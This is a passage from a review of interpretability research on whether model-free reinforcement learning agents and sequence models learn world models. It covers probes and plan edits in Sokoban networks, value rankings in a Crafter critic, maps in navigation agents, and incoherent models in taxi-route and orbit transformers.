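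The researchers then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. To the activations for squares along the short route they added the probe's direction for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the direction that leads along it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size:

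| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sometimes worked too, with success varying widely by direction, but the probe's directions did much better. The researchers had trained the probes to predict behaviour, not to change it, so the test mostly avoids the circularity that Sutter and colleagues demonstrated. However, it relies on heavy editing, as the "never" edits covered several squares and the researchers repeated them at every step. The result shows that the agent follows the plan in its memory, but gives little evidence of how the agent would work out the consequences of a small change.

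Bush and colleagues found similar plans in other networks. One was a DRC with nine layers and a single tick per move, which makes it a fairly ordinary recurrent network. Its plans for the boxes were easy to decode from layers 6 to 8. Editing those plans worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. Another was a ResNet, which has no memory and processes each board in a single pass through 24 blocks. Its plans for the boxes became clearer until about the tenth block, and its plans for its own steps until about the sixteenth, so it may decide how to move the boxes first. They also report evidence of planning in a second game, Mini PacMan, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

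### Plans that a probe finds but the agent barely uses

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and tested edits on hard levels from a standard collection instead of purpose-built ones. They changed the activations just enough to bring the probe's output to a chosen strength, then checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match:

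| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was quite accurate, but edits based on it rarely changed what the agent did. Editing the agent's own direction also had little effect here, although it had worked in over 90% of Bush and colleagues' levels. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because Bush and colleagues repeated their edits throughout a level with two workable routes.

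The best-case column counts an edit as a success if the agent follows at least one of the three alternative directions without getting the box obviously stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues added this measure because the agent tended to ignore edits that would have pushed a box into a dead end. When they stopped editing, the agent usually returned to a better plan. Both observations suggest that the network keeps checking its plan against the board.

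The agent also sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changes 60% faster while it does so. In a variant where standing still was penalized less than moving, the agent replaced some of this pacing with standing still but spent the same total number of steps in such cycles. The pacing apparently gives the network time to compute.

They looked for a value assigned to each plan but couldn't decode one. The benefit of extra thinking time also didn't correlate with how much work a standard search algorithm needed to solve the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

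### A transition rule in the weights

The most direct evidence of dynamics comes from the sequel, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the same kind of network. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for every square. Of the 96 channels, 59 record planned movements, and most of those cover a single direction. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right. The researchers could therefore read the plan without training a probe.

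To check these labels, they erased what some of the channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute their values from its other inputs. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random selection of 37 path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the earlier probe. For the agent's own movements, the success rate was 53.2%, up from 20.7% for the earlier probe. The earlier probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

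The connections between channels encode the transition rule. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every square. Suppose a box is on square 3 of a row and its target is on square 6. Pushing the box right moves it to square 4, so if the plan is to keep pushing right, the "right" channel should become active at square 4, and then at square 5. One set of kernels extends the path forwards like this. Another set extends it backwards from the target, since a box that arrives at square 6 from the left must have come from square 5, and before that from square 4. Other kernels make the path turn.

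Obstacles produce negative values. If there is a wall in the row, the kernels carry its negative value back along the path and erase the path, which lets another route grow. When two routes remain, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the first few ticks before one faded. When the researchers cut the connections between these channels, both routes stayed active. This revises the 2024 paper, which had found no evidence that the network represents several plans at once.

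The shorter route usually wins the competition because its two ends meet first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The competition doesn't work quite like a comparison of Q-values. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, but its activations are no weaker.

The kernels encode how each push changes a box's position, which the researchers describe as part of a transition model. A probe could easily miss this rule because it is in the weights, which are the same for every level, while the activations contain a plan for the current level. None of the arguments about decodability covers this case, because they all concern what the activations contain.

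Of the theoretical arguments, the one about compactness is the closest match. In Dong and colleagues' environment where the state is a string of digits, a deep network could find the best action by applying part of the environment's rule once per layer. The DRC does something similar with its repeated ticks. A rule for extending paths works on all unseen levels, where a stored list of solutions would be no help. It also works on larger boards. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, counting the outer wall, but it solved a 40×40 level when the researchers multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4.

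The architecture makes such a rule easy to learn. A convolution treats every square alike and connects only nearby squares, so the design in effect built in the fact that Sokoban's dynamics are local and the same everywhere. The network only had to learn the direction of each move and the effect of obstacles. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kernels and the same competition between routes in four more networks trained from different random seeds, but all of them had this architecture. The researchers also couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

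### What a critic's values show

Evidence about value networks is weaker. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested the critic of an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent learned with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, over 10 billion steps. It received a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and small rewards and penalties for changes in health.

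They didn't probe the critic's activations. Instead, they changed between one and three things in an observation, left everything else alone, and checked whether the predicted values came out in the order that the game's rules imply:

| Expected result | How often it held | States tested |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond with an iron pickaxe is worth more than any combination missing one or both | 95.6% | 3,483 |
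| Iron with a stone pickaxe is worth more than any combination missing one or both | 87.7% | 6,567 |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99.3% | 1,883 |
| Visible water adds most value when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health | 82.3% | 9,473 |
| Visible cows add most value when the agent is both hungry and in poor health | 83.2% | 9,692 |

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model. Their results rule out a critic that merely associates diamonds with reward. But any accurate value function has to rank these states this way, because a diamond is worth little to an agent that can't collect it. The rankings don't show that the critic represents what the agent's actions do, such as which action collects the diamond or what the square contains afterwards. Value equivalence would lead us to expect these rankings, since it requires a network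 to capture only the differences that affect return.

The choice of states also makes the tests for diamonds, iron and plants easier. These states all come from just before the agent successfully collected or ate the item, so the critic only had to recognise a reward one action away. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the diamond test doesn't measure whether the critic has learned how to reach distant diamonds.

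The critic also uses a shortcut. The agent has no memory, so the critic seems to estimate how much reward is left from the items the agent carries. In 89.1% of pairs of early and late observations, giving the agent its late-game inventory lowered the predicted value of both. This makes the diamond result more convincing, because the shortcut alone should have raised the value when the pickaxe was taken away. The same shortcut makes the test for stone inconclusive. Stone is so common that the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and the wooden pickaxe needed to mine it than to one with stone and no pickaxe. We can't tell whether the critic has failed to learn the rule or the shortcut outweighs it. The main results also come from a single training run.

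The models that Letcher and colleagues extracted from Q-values are better evidence that a value function can encode the environment's dynamics, because they were accurate enough to use in planning for new goals. But we can't infer from them what a probe would find in the critic's activations for a single input.

### Maps in memory

Several years earlier, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) had reported maps inside model-free agents. The researchers trained recurrent agents to reach given coordinates in unfamiliar buildings. The agents sensed only their own movement, but they succeeded about 95% of the time. The researchers decoded a map of the surroundings from the agents' memory. They also passed the memory of an agent that had finished its journey to a second agent, which could then take shortcuts.

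A map describes what is where, so it isn't a world model by Richens and colleagues' definition. It can still contain some of the dynamics. If the layout differs from building to building, remembering a wall amounts to knowing that a step forward from a particular spot will fail. The map lacks the general rule for how each action changes the agent's position. That rule is the same in every building, so it can stay in the weights, as it does in the Sokoban networks.

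The later theorem of Yamin and colleagues would predict memories of this kind. Two buildings can require different actions at the same coordinates, so an agent that succeeds in both must remember something that distinguishes them. The theorem doesn't require a complete map, and the agents' memories tended to leave out detours they had made while exploring.

Behaviour alone is harder to interpret. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied model-free recurrent agents in a large arena with patches of resources and the threat of predators. They report structured behaviour that resembles planning in agents with no explicit memory module or world model. This shows that designers don't need to build in a model to get such behaviour, but the agents could still have learned one. The robot Herbert also appeared to plan, and observers could tell that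 it didn't only because they knew its rules.

### Policies that learn from examples

Some policies learn by predicting recorded behaviour instead of earning reward. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained on goal-directed behaviour in a gridworld. The training data didn't label the subgoals, but linear probes could partly decode them from the frozen network. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% halfway through the network. Knowing the current subgoal helps to predict the next action, so the training objective encourages the network to represent it. But a subgoal doesn't specify what any action would do, so decoding it isn't evidence of a transition function.

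*PreWAM* (2026) introduces a vision-language-action policy, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The policy learns both to generate actions and to predict how the visual scene will change over short, medium and long horizons. Both tasks train the same vision-language network, and the designers remove the predictor before deployment. As with the encoders of MR.Q, finding representations of future states in the deployed policy wouldn't show that action training alone produces them.

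### Good predictions from incoherent models

Two studies of sequence models show that good performance can be misleading. The models learned to predict the next item in a sequence and are not reinforcement learning agents, so the results don't contradict any theorem about such agents.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always gave valid directions. To test whether the models also kept track of location, the researchers compared routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The same continuations should be possible after such routes, but the models often treated them differently. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, and it included streets that don't exist and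 couldn't physically fit.

The errors hurt performance when conditions changed. When researchers forced a detour at around 1% of turns, the success rate of a model trained on shortest routes fell from nearly perfect to about two-thirds. A model trained on random journeys did much better.

A detour is a kind of distribution shift, so this pattern is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which derives a causal model from robustness to such shifts, not from good performance under normal conditions. The same reasoning may also explain why the Sokoban networks learned a more coherent rule. Manhattan's streets never changed during training, so a model could do well by learning which turns usually follow each other. In Sokoban, the walls, boxes and targets differ from level to level, so familiar sequences of moves are much less useful.

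*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in physics. A transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted the planets' positions accurately. The researchers then trained it further on a small amount of data to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions didn't follow Newton's law, and the formulas that best fitted them differed between samples of solar systems.

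This test shows which regularities the network reuses for a new task, and a probe might still have found traces of the force in its activations. But the network had little need to represent the force for its original task. A planet orbiting a single star follows an ellipse, and a model can extend that ellipse from the planet's earlier positions without calculating the force.
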